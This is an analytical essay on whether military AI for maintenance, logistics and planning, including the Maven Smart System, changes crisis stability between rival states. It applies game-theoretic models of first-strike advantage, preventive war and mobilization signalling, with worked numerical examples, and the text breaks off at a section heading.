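# Whether AI in military maintenance, logistics and planning changes crisis stability

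## What crisis stability is and how support AI could affect it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which aircraft parts will fail, to route supplies and to draft plans. These uses may change how soon a force can fight. Suppose two states are in a dispute that could end in war, and one of them can now get its aircraft, ships and supplies ready in days instead of weeks. If that makes waiting more dangerous for the other state, its leaders have a new reason to attack early.

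Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains enough by striking first to want to do so. The idea grew out of the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, credits its first full statement to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack can itself push a government to attack. This can happen even when neither side wants war, if each suspects that the other is about to strike and believes that striking first brings a real advantage. Schelling did not claim that this fear was the main cause of wars, but it can start one when relations are already close to breaking.

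Acton limits the term "crisis stability" to nuclear weapons and to a single motive, the fear that the other side is about to use them. Support AI is AI used for maintenance, logistics or planning that does not itself select or engage targets. It is used mostly with conventional forces, so a wider definition fits it better. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a paper from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, defines the term to cover any incentive to pre-empt or escalate.

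Nuclear weapons are still relevant because of entanglement, the sharing of equipment, bases, networks or staff between nuclear and conventional forces. The United States assigns nuclear-capable stealth bombers to conventional strikes on ships, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in June 2025. A maintenance tool that lets more of those bombers fly conventional missions therefore also increases the number of nuclear-capable aircraft in the air.

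### Readiness and mobilization

Readiness is the share of a force that could carry out its mission now or at short notice. The Pentagon defines it more loosely, as the ability "to fight and meet the demands of assigned missions". *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (Herrera, 2020), a guide for members of the US Congress, lists the measures that officials use to assess it. A familiar one for aircraft is the mission capable rate, roughly the share of planes able to fly at least one of their assigned missions.

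Mobilization is the process of moving people, equipment and supplies from peacetime arrangements to readiness for combat. *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on the subject, lists twelve interdependent resource areas, including manpower, transportation, the industrial base, legal authorities and host-nation support. Software may speed up transportation but not a call-up of reservists that still needs a signature, in which case mobilization as a whole moves only as fast as its slowest part.

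Faster mobilization is not dangerous in itself, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two states each need ten days to get ready, and each notices the other's preparations after two days and then starts its own. If state A starts first, it is ready on day ten and state B on day twelve. A therefore has a first-strike window of two days, a period in which it could attack before B is ready to respond. If software cuts A's preparation time to four days, A is ready on day four and B still on day twelve, so the window grows to eight days. If B has the same software, it is ready on day six, and the window is two days again.

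The two governments have still lost time. Before the software, B had eight days between noticing A's preparations and facing an A that could attack. With software on both sides, it has two. A one-sided gain widens the window, while an equal gain leaves it unchanged but shortens the time for diplomacy. That time may be short anyway. In *First Things First*, a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might unfold, Goldstein expects the pressure to escalate to be highest early on.

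### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A government attacks pre-emptively because it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes the two by what leaders want. Leaders who pre-empt do not want war but see no choice, while those who attack preventively want war soon, so as not to risk fighting on worse terms in a few years.

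Support AI could increase either fear. In the example above, State B has grounds for pre-emption because it sees A getting ready eight days ahead of it. But B's leaders might also look at A's software when there is no crisis, conclude that A's air force will soon be ready at all times while their own is not, and consider going to war before that happens. Crisis stability strictly concerns pre-emption, but preventive reasoning also affects crises, because a government that expects to decline may see the current dispute as its last good chance to fight.

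A rival's improving logistics, as well as its weapons, can help motivate a preventive war. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian railway, once complete, would let Russia bring much more force to bear in East Asia. Russia's growing Far Eastern fleet and its fortification of the naval base at Port Arthur also worried Tokyo, so it is hard to say how much the railway alone contributed to the decision.

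Levy expects the temptation to grow with the size of the coming shift in power, its permanence, and perhaps its speed. Leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise may judge by how fast it is rising. Outsiders cannot count software as they count ships, so they may rely heavily on how fast it seems to spread. Levy also expects the temptation to weaken when a worried state has other ways to protect itself, and a state that fears a rival's logistics software can try to buy or write its own. Levy considers it an unexplored question which kinds of shift frighten governments most, so we cannot assume that a rival having fewer grounded aircraft would be one of them.

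### Three uses, and the Maven Smart System

Predictive maintenance software looks for signs that a part is about to fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. American airmen who work on C-130 transport planes developed one such system, which could raise readiness and save billions of dollars, according to *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026).

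During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for all American forces, put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre, and they built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. One tool gave the commander a summary of the past day's movements, including how many ran late, in about 15 seconds. The command's chief data and AI officer said in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) that four or five people used to spend hours on that work.

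Planning is the least settled of these uses. American staffs plan each day's air sorties on a 72-hour cycle that is decades old. In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that a decision support system would give the military a chance to rethink that cycle. Such a system is software that gathers data and offers assessments or options to a human, who decides. The idea is still only a proposal. The main obstacle CSET found was the data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets at individual units.

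Much of the American work runs on the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. The platform combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship positions and intelligence reports in one interface. Its AI models mark possible targets, and an operator can then compare the available aircraft and weapons, order a strike and watch the result. Transportation Command's applications run on the same platform, and the Pentagon is adding data on readiness, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

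The same AI system, Maven, is used for both targeting and support. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It also helps move cargo. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A foreign intelligence service cannot tell from that figure whether the new users plan strikes or schedule fuel deliveries.

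### From saved hours to a rival's decision

Support AI changes crisis stability only through a chain of effects:

1. The software saves time or raises readiness.
2. The saving changes what the force can do in a crisis.
3. The rival notices the change, or imagines one.
4. The rival's leaders then judge striking or waiting differently.

Any link in this chain can break, and even the gain in readiness is uncertain. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force's New Sustainment Plan* describes readiness across the service's aircraft in late 2026 as stubbornly low. *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps gave the tool to its MV-22 Osprey squadrons after lawmakers had examined the aircraft's plummeting readiness rates. Neither report shows that the tools fail. Forces adopt them because readiness is poor, which makes before-and-after comparisons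 hard to interpret.

Saving staff time may also change nothing outside the office. A summary that takes 15 seconds instead of a morning frees several staff officers, but it doesn't get a cargo ship across the Pacific any faster. *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) describes a tool that comes closer to the movement of supplies, a "logistics decision engine" that the Marine Corps was testing for a whole theatre of war in August 2026. At the conference that Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that American forces had hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that the department was not good at tying its supply and logistics data together. Stanley said that whether its supply chains could sustain such a war for months or years was "a challenge".

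A rival may underestimate or overestimate what the software does. A satellite image can show a loaded train but not a better spare-parts forecast, so a real gain can go unseen. Stanley also described the result of combining AI with reworked military procedures as "magic on the battlefield", and a rival that believes such claims may fear a capability that does not exist.

Fear affects crisis stability only if it changes a decision. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* raises the concern that the military advantages of rapid offensive moves make both governments readier to take serious risks. China might act pre-emptively against American forces, and the United States and Taiwan might risk appearing to prepare a strike on the mainland. But leaders' decisions depend on more than readiness and speed. Acton lists emotion, pressure, bad advice, misperception and poor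 communication among the factors that can contribute to a decision to pre-empt, and support AI has no obvious effect on several of them.

### How the chain can run towards stability

If software helps mechanics repair damaged aircraft and helps planners reroute fuel after an attack has wrecked a port, a rival gains less from striking first. The side that recovers quickly also has less reason to fear a first strike, and its leaders can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. First-strike advantage, the difference between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if the other side does, therefore falls for both states.

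But the same software may let the same force put more aircraft into an opening attack. That would raise its chance of winning if it strikes first and lower its rival's chance of surviving the attack, so both sides would gain more from striking first. The net effect depends on whether the tools help more with attack or with recovery, and a maintenance tool can easily help with both. Formal models address how large the advantage of striking first must be before peace fails.

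The same military preparation can reassure one side and alarm the other. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came dangerously close to the American East Coast. The United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed planes from them, which made the bombers harder to destroy in one attack. Acton counts this among the steps that make forces more survivable but can also send escalatory signals, including ones that leaders never meant to send.

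The SIPRI researchers warn that a cyberattack could slow or disable a military AI system at a crucial moment. If a force can repair and resupply itself quickly only while its network is up, an adversary has a reason to attack the network first, which removes some of the stabilizing effect of fast recovery.

### What the evidence can settle

Maintenance records and accounts of deployed programmes can help show whether the software saves time and whether more aircraft fly as a result, but they contain almost nothing about how a rival interpreted the change. The best evidence of that is what foreign governments and analysts have written and said, which can show that they noticed a change and what they claim to fear. Governments also make public statements to influence others, so a public complaint is weak evidence of a private fear.

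Past crises are the only evidence of how real leaders chose between striking and waiting while a rival prepared. Those crises involved railways and reserve call-ups, not AI, so they are informative only to the extent that AI has similar effects. In experiments and simulated crises, researchers can change one feature, such as how quickly the other side can move, and see whether choices change. However, the players risk nothing, and few have held high office.

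Formal models can be used to work out when speed would make a first strike attractive, given assumptions about the forces and what each side knows, but not to show that those assumptions hold. Cold War modellers put great effort into simulating nuclear exchanges because silo hardness and missile accuracy were easy to quantify, and they mostly left out the human side of the decision. Acton thinks the models had some value and deserved much of the criticism they got, but sees no reason to abandon the concept of crisis stability because of their flaws.

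Hardly anyone has tested the whole chain directly. In 2025 the SIPRI researchers wrote that the influence of military AI on nuclear escalation, including AI outside nuclear systems, was relatively underexplored. Their paper concentrates on decision support systems and on autonomy in weapons that could hit nuclear forces, and leaves out maintenance and supply.

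## Formal models of the advantage of striking first

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a later edition (Schelling, 1980), the chapter begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects the burglar to shoot, and each further layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire first.

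Schelling modelled the advantage of striking first by assigning a value to each outcome. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. A side that trusts the other not to attack gains nothing by attacking. Schelling then gave each side a known probability of attacking anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. If that probability is 20 percent for each, a side that tries to keep the peace can expect 0.64 and a side that attacks 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice when the probability passes 50 percent.

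If neither side's own chance of attacking is high enough to make the other shoot, both can see that, so neither needs to worry that the other will shoot out of fear. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) likewise studied games that stay completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage.

In Schelling's game, the switching point, which is the level of suspicion at which a calculating government attacks, equals 1 minus the value of a surprise attack. If support AI put more aircraft into an opening raid and raised the value of surprise from 0.5 to 0.7, the switching point would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent.

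Schelling found a spiral of fear among players who act on nerves. If fear makes me more likely to shoot, you see this and grow more afraid, which frightens me further. Imperfect warning systems can have the same effect on calm governments. Such a system can miss an attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid tells its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely and gives its rival a reason to do the same.

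Shorter preparation times could intensify this process. In the earlier example, when both sides use the software, B has two days instead of eight to check a doubtful report and may act on weaker evidence. Schelling thought that a side in this position could gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's alarm system.

### Fearon's condition

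The burglar and the homeowner could perhaps avoid violence by talking, since each wants peace as long as the other does. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a harder problem, in which two gunslingers each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can make a believable promise not to shoot, because there is no sheriff to enforce it and a dead man cannot punish the person who broke it.

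Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A now holds a share x of it and B holds the rest. A wins everything with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. War costs c_A to A and c_B to B, in the same units. Both governments know these numbers and care only about the average outcome.

By attacking, A can expect p_f − c_A. A therefore leaves the peace alone only if x is at least that large. If B attacks, B wins with probability 1 − p_s and can expect 1 − p_s − c_B. B now holds 1 − x, and this is enough to keep B from attacking only if x is at most p_s + c_B. Neither side attacks if

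p_f − c_A ≤ x ≤ p_s + c_B

Some value of x can meet both requirements only if the lower limit is not above the upper one. Rearranged, that gives

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

The left side is the first-strike advantage, so a peaceful division exists only if that advantage is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. When it is larger, both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, because war is wasteful and they cannot both go first. But at every such division, at least one side does better by attacking.

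### What support AI does to the numbers

The table uses hypothetical numbers to show what happens as support AI changes the two probabilities. Both costs are 0.1 and A holds 0.52.

| Situation | p_f | p_s | Least A will accept | Most B will let A hold | Result with A holding 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Peace holds |
| Software helps A only when A attacks first | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | No peaceful division exists |
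| Software mainly helps A recover from a blow | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | A wants more |
| Both sides attack better | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No peaceful division exists |
| Both sides recover better | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Peace holds |

If the software helps A only when A attacks first, B cannot prevent war by making concessions. If B raises A's share to the 0.60 that A now requires, B keeps 0.40, less than the 0.45 it could expect by attacking first. If B concedes less, A does better by attacking.

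Recovery software cuts the first-strike advantage from 0.15 to 0.10 and doubles the width of the peaceful range, so by the usual measure the situation is more stable. But it also moves the whole range up, and A's current share of 0.52 now falls below it. A can expect 0.55 from an attack, so it has a reason to demand more or fight. B does better by giving way, because ceding another 0.03 leaves it with 0.45, while a war that A starts would leave it with 0.25.

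B may not offer enough in time if it underestimates A's determination. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, call a state in A's position dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division. They found that a low offer from B need not lead to war, because A can make a counteroffer, as long as A is patient enough to wait for the answer. A may not be patient enough if its leader expects to lose office soon or if B is mobilizing during the talks, although they mention mobilization without including it in their model. Software that speeds up B's mobilization could therefore make A less willing to keep talking.

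In the last two rows, both sides get the software. Equal gains left the first-strike window unchanged in the earlier example of preparation times, but here they change the peaceful range. When both sides get better at attacking, each gains more from going first and the peaceful range disappears. When both get better at recovering, the range widens and still contains 0.52. So what the tools improve matters more than whether one side has a lead in them, at least when the lead is small.

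Small changes can also upset a particular settlement while others remain possible. Starting from the first row, A becomes dissatisfied once p_f passes 0.62, but some peaceful division remains until p_f passes 0.65. A rise of 0.02 is enough here only because 0.52 lies so close to the edge of the range.

Some support AI might lower A's costs of war without making victory more likely, for instance by saving damaged aircraft that A would otherwise write off. In the first row, a fall in A's costs from 0.10 to 0.04 also closes the range, because the two sides' costs then total 0.14, less than the first-strike advantage of 0.15. Fearon shows that lower costs of attacking alone would only narrow the range. He adds that an offensive technology may instead make both total victory and total defeat more likely, which may make governments that care most about survival more reluctant to fight.

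Fearon doubts that the extreme case, with no peaceful division, has ever caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of going first, none of them reasoned that one side would always want to attack however they settled the dispute, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of peaceful divisions and so make other problems, such as bluffing and misjudged resolve, more dangerous. The practical danger from support AI is therefore more likely to be a narrower range than an empty one.

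### Gains that have not arrived yet

In the table the software already works, but B may instead learn that A is about to install it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains when B would attack before A's gains arrive. Suppose that A and B each have an even chance of winning today, and that war would destroy a fifth of what they dispute. B can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from fighting now. If B waits and A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, A could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting, so B must concede that much and keeps 0.36, which is less than it can expect from fighting now. If A's chance rises only to 0.7, B must concede 0.56 and keeps 0.44, so it has no reason to attack.

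In general, if war destroys a fraction d of the prize and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, B attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

provided that B cares about the future almost as much as the present. With d at a fifth, Δ has to exceed 0.25. A rise of 0.10, which would be a great deal to expect from maintenance software, leads to preventive war only if war would destroy less than about 9 percent of the prize.

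A would promise not to use its new strength, but B has no reason to believe it, because A will gain by breaking the promise later. In Fearon's version of the argument, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. Fearon's main example is Germany's worry in 1914 about Russia's growing power.

Levy thought that the speed of a shift in power might matter, and in Powell's account it does. If A's strength grows slowly, A can compensate B a little at a time, and no single step is large enough to be worth a war. Software may spread through a force faster than a shipyard can build ships, so the same gain in strength could be more dangerous if it comes from software. But much of that gain can't come until spare parts and trained mechanics are available.

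Powell also treats pre-emption as a shift in power. A government that keeps negotiating gives up its chance to strike first and passes that chance to its rival. This strengthens the rival at once, and if the shift is large enough, the government attacks instead of making another offer. A wide first-strike window fits this description well, because when A is ready days before B, each day A spends negotiating uses up part of its lead.

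A separate mechanism in Powell's paper has the opposite implication. A state may go to war because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Software that makes readiness cheaper would weaken this motive.

Fearon suggests that a rising state may be able to avoid attack by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over, much as the European powers once compensated each other for gains in territory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with far more powerful AI than a logistics tool, but it similarly suggests that adversaries may hold off from preventive war if they become more confident that the leading state would not trample them. A state could share a tool for predicting engine failures more easily than it could give up a province, but its rival would still have to believe that it had shared the version it actually uses.

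### When toughness provokes and when it deters

B may respond to A's improved readiness without attacking. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, study how one side's toughness changes the other side's behaviour. In their game, two states each hold part of a territory, and each can challenge the division by moving forces into the other's part or leave it alone. If only one challenges, the other chooses whether to concede or fight. If both challenge, they fight. Each state knows its own cost of challenging but not its rival's.

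Under some conditions, a state that expects its rival to challenge becomes more willing to challenge too. Economists call such actions strategic complements, and a show of toughness then provokes the rival. Under other conditions, the state becomes more cautious, like a driver in a game of chicken who thinks the other car will not swerve. The actions are then strategic substitutes, and a show of toughness deters the rival.

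Baliga and Sjöström found that toughness provokes an opponent when the losses from war are fairly small and the advantage of moving first is large. The result also assumes that each side minds losing territory more than it values gaining the same amount. Otherwise toughness deters, as it always does when there is no first-mover advantage.

Suppose that two equally strong states each hold half the territory, that each values its half at about 0.71 of the whole (the square root of a half), and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The formulas then put the dividing line at a first-mover advantage of about 0.29, meaning that the side that moves first wins 79 percent of the time instead of 50. If war reduces each side's payoff by more than about 0.21, toughness deters however large the advantage is. Spare-parts forecasts or faster fuel deliveries seem unlikely to have an effect as large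 as 0.29, so on these figures a rival would be more likely to back down than to attack.

But that result applies to land grabs, where a state can always avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, which is closer to Schelling's problem, a large first-mover advantage could make a tough stance provoke the other side even when war would be very damaging. Their model is therefore a better guide to the months before a crisis, when governments are deciding how hard to push, than to its last days.

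They also analyse defensive investments that lower a state's own cost of war, such as missile defences. Software that speeds up repairs after an attack is similar. Such investments can make a state bolder, which may alarm its rival, but they can also make it less willing to concede, so the rival has less to gain from a challenge. A state that would already rather fight than give up everything becomes less willing to concede but no more aggressive, so its rival challenges it less, whether toughness usually deters or provokes. Only a state that would concede everything to avoid war becomes bolder, and its investment can backfire if toughness provokes.

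In a further variant, a weaker state grows stronger relative to its rival. If the two states' shares of territory initially matched their strength, a small gain by the weaker state makes conflict more likely, because it challenges more often and the stronger state does not yet back down often enough to offset this. Once the rising state is strong enough, its rival backs down more often and further gains lower the risk of conflict. If support AI brings a state's poorly maintained force up to standard, that state might pass through both stages.

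### Why nuclear retaliation can swamp small changes

Fearon's condition compares the first-strike advantage with the costs of war, and nuclear weapons raise those costs greatly. In the earlier case, where software helps A only when it attacks first, p_f is 0.70, p_s is 0.45 and no peaceful division exists. If any war between A and B also carries a 1 percent chance of a nuclear exchange, and each side counts such an exchange as a loss ten times as large as everything in dispute, each side's cost rises by 0.1. The peaceful range then reappears, from 0.50 to 0.65, and includes the existing share of 0.52. With a 5 percent chance, the two sides' costs add up to 1.2. Since a first-strike advantage can never exceed 1, no software could then eliminate the peaceful range.

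Nuclear deterrence works only if some weapons would survive a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build very powerful AI, includes a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal and D the damage if it fails. Ignoring the cost of mounting the strike, a government would strike only if success were worth at least D(1 − π)/π. This threshold is D if the strike has a 50% chance of working and 9D if it has a 10% chance.

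A government may have reason to strike first even if it expects terrible retaliation. Powell (1989) explains that if it thinks nuclear war is coming anyway, a pre-emptive strike may look like the lesser evil. Ellsberg's RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) defines the "critical risk" as the probability of being attacked at which a government is indifferent between waiting and striking. It equals the government's loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first, with both losses measured against peace.

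Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and suffering a first strike at −100. The critical risk, meaning the probability of an enemy attack above which striking first is the better choice, is then 60 percent. If the enemy moves missiles to submarines that no first strike could reach, the value of striking first might fall to −95, which would raise the critical risk to 95 percent.

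Ellsberg's example was a plan to place American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added a good deal to an American first strike, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed most of them. With the numbers above, that might change the Soviet payoff for striking first only from −60 to −62, and the payoff for being struck first from −100 to −150. The critical risk would then fall to about 41 percent, so the Soviet Union would have a reason to strike first on weaker evidence of an American attack.

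The same distinction applies to support AI. Software that keeps more bombers flyable at a few exposed bases resembles the missiles in Europe, while software that helps crews disperse the bombers and repair them at many airfields is closer to the submarines. When conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, a gain in readiness that would hardly matter in a purely conventional war could matter more, because it could change the nuclear forces' chances of survival.

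The prospect of heavy losses may also encourage smaller provocations. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, when the losses from war would be small, increasing them somewhat raises the probability of conflict, because each side expects the other to concede more and so challenges more often. Larger losses make both sides more careful only beyond a certain point. Nuclear weapons can therefore make a deliberate first strike senseless without ruling out risky moves in which faster deployment is an advantage.

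The costs also matter only relative to the stakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that states would risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI more capable than people. Nobody expects a maintenance tool to provide that advantage, but a government that could not tell such a tool from the more capable AI might overestimate the stakes.

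### What the models leave out

The models don't show how software changes the chance of winning. Fearon takes p_f and p_s as given. If a tool raises the share of flyable aircraft from 60 to 65 percent, the models provide no way to calculate the change in p_f. It might be 0.02, which would upset the settlement in the table, or it might be zero because the force runs out of missiles first.

The probabilities also stay fixed while the two sides decide. In a real crisis they change daily as forces get ready, and governments change them on purpose. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilization costs money whether or not war follows and also raises the chance of winning, so it both signals resolve and prepares for war.

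In the basic model, both governments agree on the odds of winning. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how much their estimates can differ. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how a decade of reform had improved their army. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia prepare. A state with good repair software has the same problem, since it can hardly prove that it would recover from an attack without revealing which bases and depots matter most.

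The rival is also unlikely to infer the other side's military strength from a tougher bargaining position. Fearon knew of no clear instance of leaders in an international crisis lowering their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side refused to back down. They did often revise their view of how willing the other side was to fight.

Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell sketches a case in which a ruling faction chooses war because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. Faster logistics would not create that motive but might make a quick victory look easier.

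Many of the models cover a single confrontation. In a two-period example, Baliga and Sjöström found that players who cared only about the present each had a 20 percent chance of challenging, so the chance of conflict was 4 percent. Players who cared equally about both rounds did not challenge in the first, because a rival that loses territory in one round becomes more aggressive in the next. States that expect to remain neighbors may therefore be slower to exploit a temporary lead in readiness than a one-round model implies.

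Even with accurate inputs, these models leave the outbreak of war partly to chance. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's theory, the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, support AI could narrow the range of settlements that two states both prefer to war, and still no war might follow for years. If a war did break out, that would not prove the software had caused it.

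## Mobilization as a signal and a source of warning

A government in a crisis can improve its chance of winning a war by mobilizing. A rival that notices the mobilization learns that the government could soon fight, and may infer that it is willing to. AI in maintenance, logistics and planning could weaken both inferences. If a force can get ready with little effort or expense, its readiness shows little about its government's resolve. If it can get ready quickly or out of sight, the rival has less time to react.

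### Why rivals believe mobilization more than words

A government that would never fight can make a threat as easily as one that would. The American political scientist Robert Jervis therefore distinguished in 1970 between signals, which a bluffer can easily send, and indices, as Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a survey of his work. Indices are hard to fake because they demand too much of a state or are too much a part of what it is. A call-up of reservists is closer to an index than a speech about national honour, which is a signal, because even a bluffing government would have to take the same people out of their jobs.

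Travlos (2019), in *Mobilization Follies in International Relations*, distinguishes putting regular troops on alert, which affects few people outside the armed forces, from calling up civilians and taking over civilian infrastructure, which disrupts the whole country. The Greek statesman Eleftherios Venizelos wrote in 1934 of "how detested in all conditions is a general mobilization". Most AI used in military support speeds up work inside the armed forces, such as repairs and loading schedules, so a call-up remains as informative a signal as before unless a force becomes so efficient that it can fight without one.

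Words can carry some information too. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat may damage the whole relationship with the state that receives it, so a government with little resolve has a reason not to make one.

### Slantchev's model

Theorists have described two ways to make a threat believable. A government can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back whatever happens, or tie its hands, by making backing down less attractive compared with fighting. Slantchev argued that mobilization does both, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive.

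In Slantchev's model, a defender holds a territory that a challenger may want. Only the challenger knows the value it places on the territory, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

1. The defender decides how much to spend on mobilizing.
2. The challenger sees this and either leaves the territory alone or mobilizes, at a level it chooses.
3. The defender gives up the territory, attacks, or stands firm.
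4. If the defender stands firm, the challenger attacks or backs down.

In Slantchev's model, the chance of winning depends on each side's share of the forces mobilized. The side that waits has a very slight advantage, so the defender never attacks first. The model is therefore about what mobilization communicates rather than the first-strike advantage, although Slantchev reports that the central results also hold when there is one.

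In one example, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender, and war would cost the defender 0.2 and the challenger 0.35. The defender spends only 0.07 on mobilizing. The challenger has to spend 0.33 to force a concession, so only challengers who value the territory above 0.33 do so. They make up 67 percent of possible challengers, and the defender concedes to all of them.

Of the challengers who mobilize, 13 percent are bluffing. They value the territory between 0.33 and 0.42 and would back down if the defender stood firm, leaving it with a territory worth 0.6. Against the other 87 percent, a defender that stands firm fights a war it has only an 18 percent chance of winning, and it ends up about 0.09 worse off than if it had conceded. The expected gains and losses roughly cancel out, so calling the bluff is not worth it. Before the challenger mobilizes, the defender has a 9 percent chance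 of facing a bluffer and a 58 percent chance of facing a challenger who would fight. Mobilization raises these chances to 13 and 87 percent, because the least interested challengers have dropped out, and it also lowers what the defender can expect from a war.

Fearon, who studied sunk costs and tied hands separately, found no bluffing in either case. A leader who stakes a reputation on a threat loses nothing if the rival gives way, so a determined leader can raise the stakes until no bluffer would match them. In Slantchev's model, a determined challenger has to pay for every extra unit it mobilizes, so it stops at the level that wins the concession, and some bluffers are willing to mobilize that much too. The defender could deter all of them by spending about 0.28 at the start, but it would lose more that way than it does from the bluffing. Nobody calls a bluff in the model. Slantchev suspects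 that this is because only the challenger's resolve is hidden, and that if the defender's were hidden too, some bluffers would face a defender who was ready to resist.

In a second example, war costs the challenger only 0.01. The defender now spends 0.25, and nobody bluffs, but war becomes possible. Challengers who value the territory below 0.36 stay out. Those above 0.55 spend 0.50 and get a concession. Those in between mobilize less and fight, so a smaller mobilization can lead to war when a larger one leads to peace. The chance of war is 19 percent at the start and 30 percent once the challenger has mobilized.

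Some of these wars happen because the defender doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory. If the defender knew the value was 0.5, it would spend 0.37 and the challenger would give up. Because it doesn't know this, it spends 0.25, which is too much for it to back down afterwards and too little to deter the challenger.

### If mobilizing becomes cheaper

Slantchev did not study a fall in the cost of mobilizing, but the first example can be extended to cover one. Suppose support AI halves the challenger's cost per unit of force, while the defender still spends 0.07. A mobilization of 0.33 now costs 0.165, so every challenger who values the territory above 0.165 can afford it. Bluffers then make up 31 percent of those who mobilize, and the defender does better by standing firm.

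The challenger must now mobilize about 0.53, up from 0.33, to get the same concession. This costs it about 0.27, so 73 percent of possible challengers now take part, up from 67 percent, and 18 percent of those are bluffing, up from 13 percent. In this example, cheaper mobilization leads to larger mobilizations and more challenges, and the defender learns less from each one. It does not lead to war, but the calculation leaves out that a defender who expected these changes would probably adjust its own spending.

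A government may also mobilize without meaning to signal anything. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation on crises over Berlin and Kosovo, treats mobilization as a hedge in case deterrence fails, and argues that the hedge is worth more when it adds more to a state's strength in war and when the government is pessimistic about deterrence. If software keeps more aircraft flyable for the same money, cautious governments have more reason to mobilize, and a rival will find it harder to tell a cautious government from an aggressive one.

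Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that autonomous weapons let armed forces project power at low cost and so make threats more credible without large-scale mobilization. This seems to contradict the argument above, but both can be true because the cost of fighting differs from the cost of preparing to fight. In Slantchev's second example, the challenger's threat is believable because war would cost it so little. Maintenance and supply software could lower both costs, and its net effect on credibility would depend on which fell further.

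### If mobilizing becomes quicker or never stops

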